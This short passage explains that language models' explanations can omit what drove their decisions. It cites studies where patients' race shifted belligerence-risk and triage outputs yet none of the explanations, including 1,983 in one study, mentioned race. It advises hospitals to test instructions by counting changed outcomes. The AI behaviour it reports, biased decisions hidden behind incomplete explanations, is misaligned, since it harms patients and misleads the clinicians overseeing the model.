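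A model's explanation can also leave out something that influenced its decision. When Ahsan and Wallace made their models treat patients as Black, none of the explanations for the higher risk of belligerence mentioned race. Wang and colleagues had two of their models explain every decision. In the cases where the Black and White versions ended at different triage levels, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

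A hospital therefore has to test an instruction by running the same cases with and without it, several times for each identity, and counting how many decisions in each group changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. It cannot judge the instruction by reading the model's explanations.
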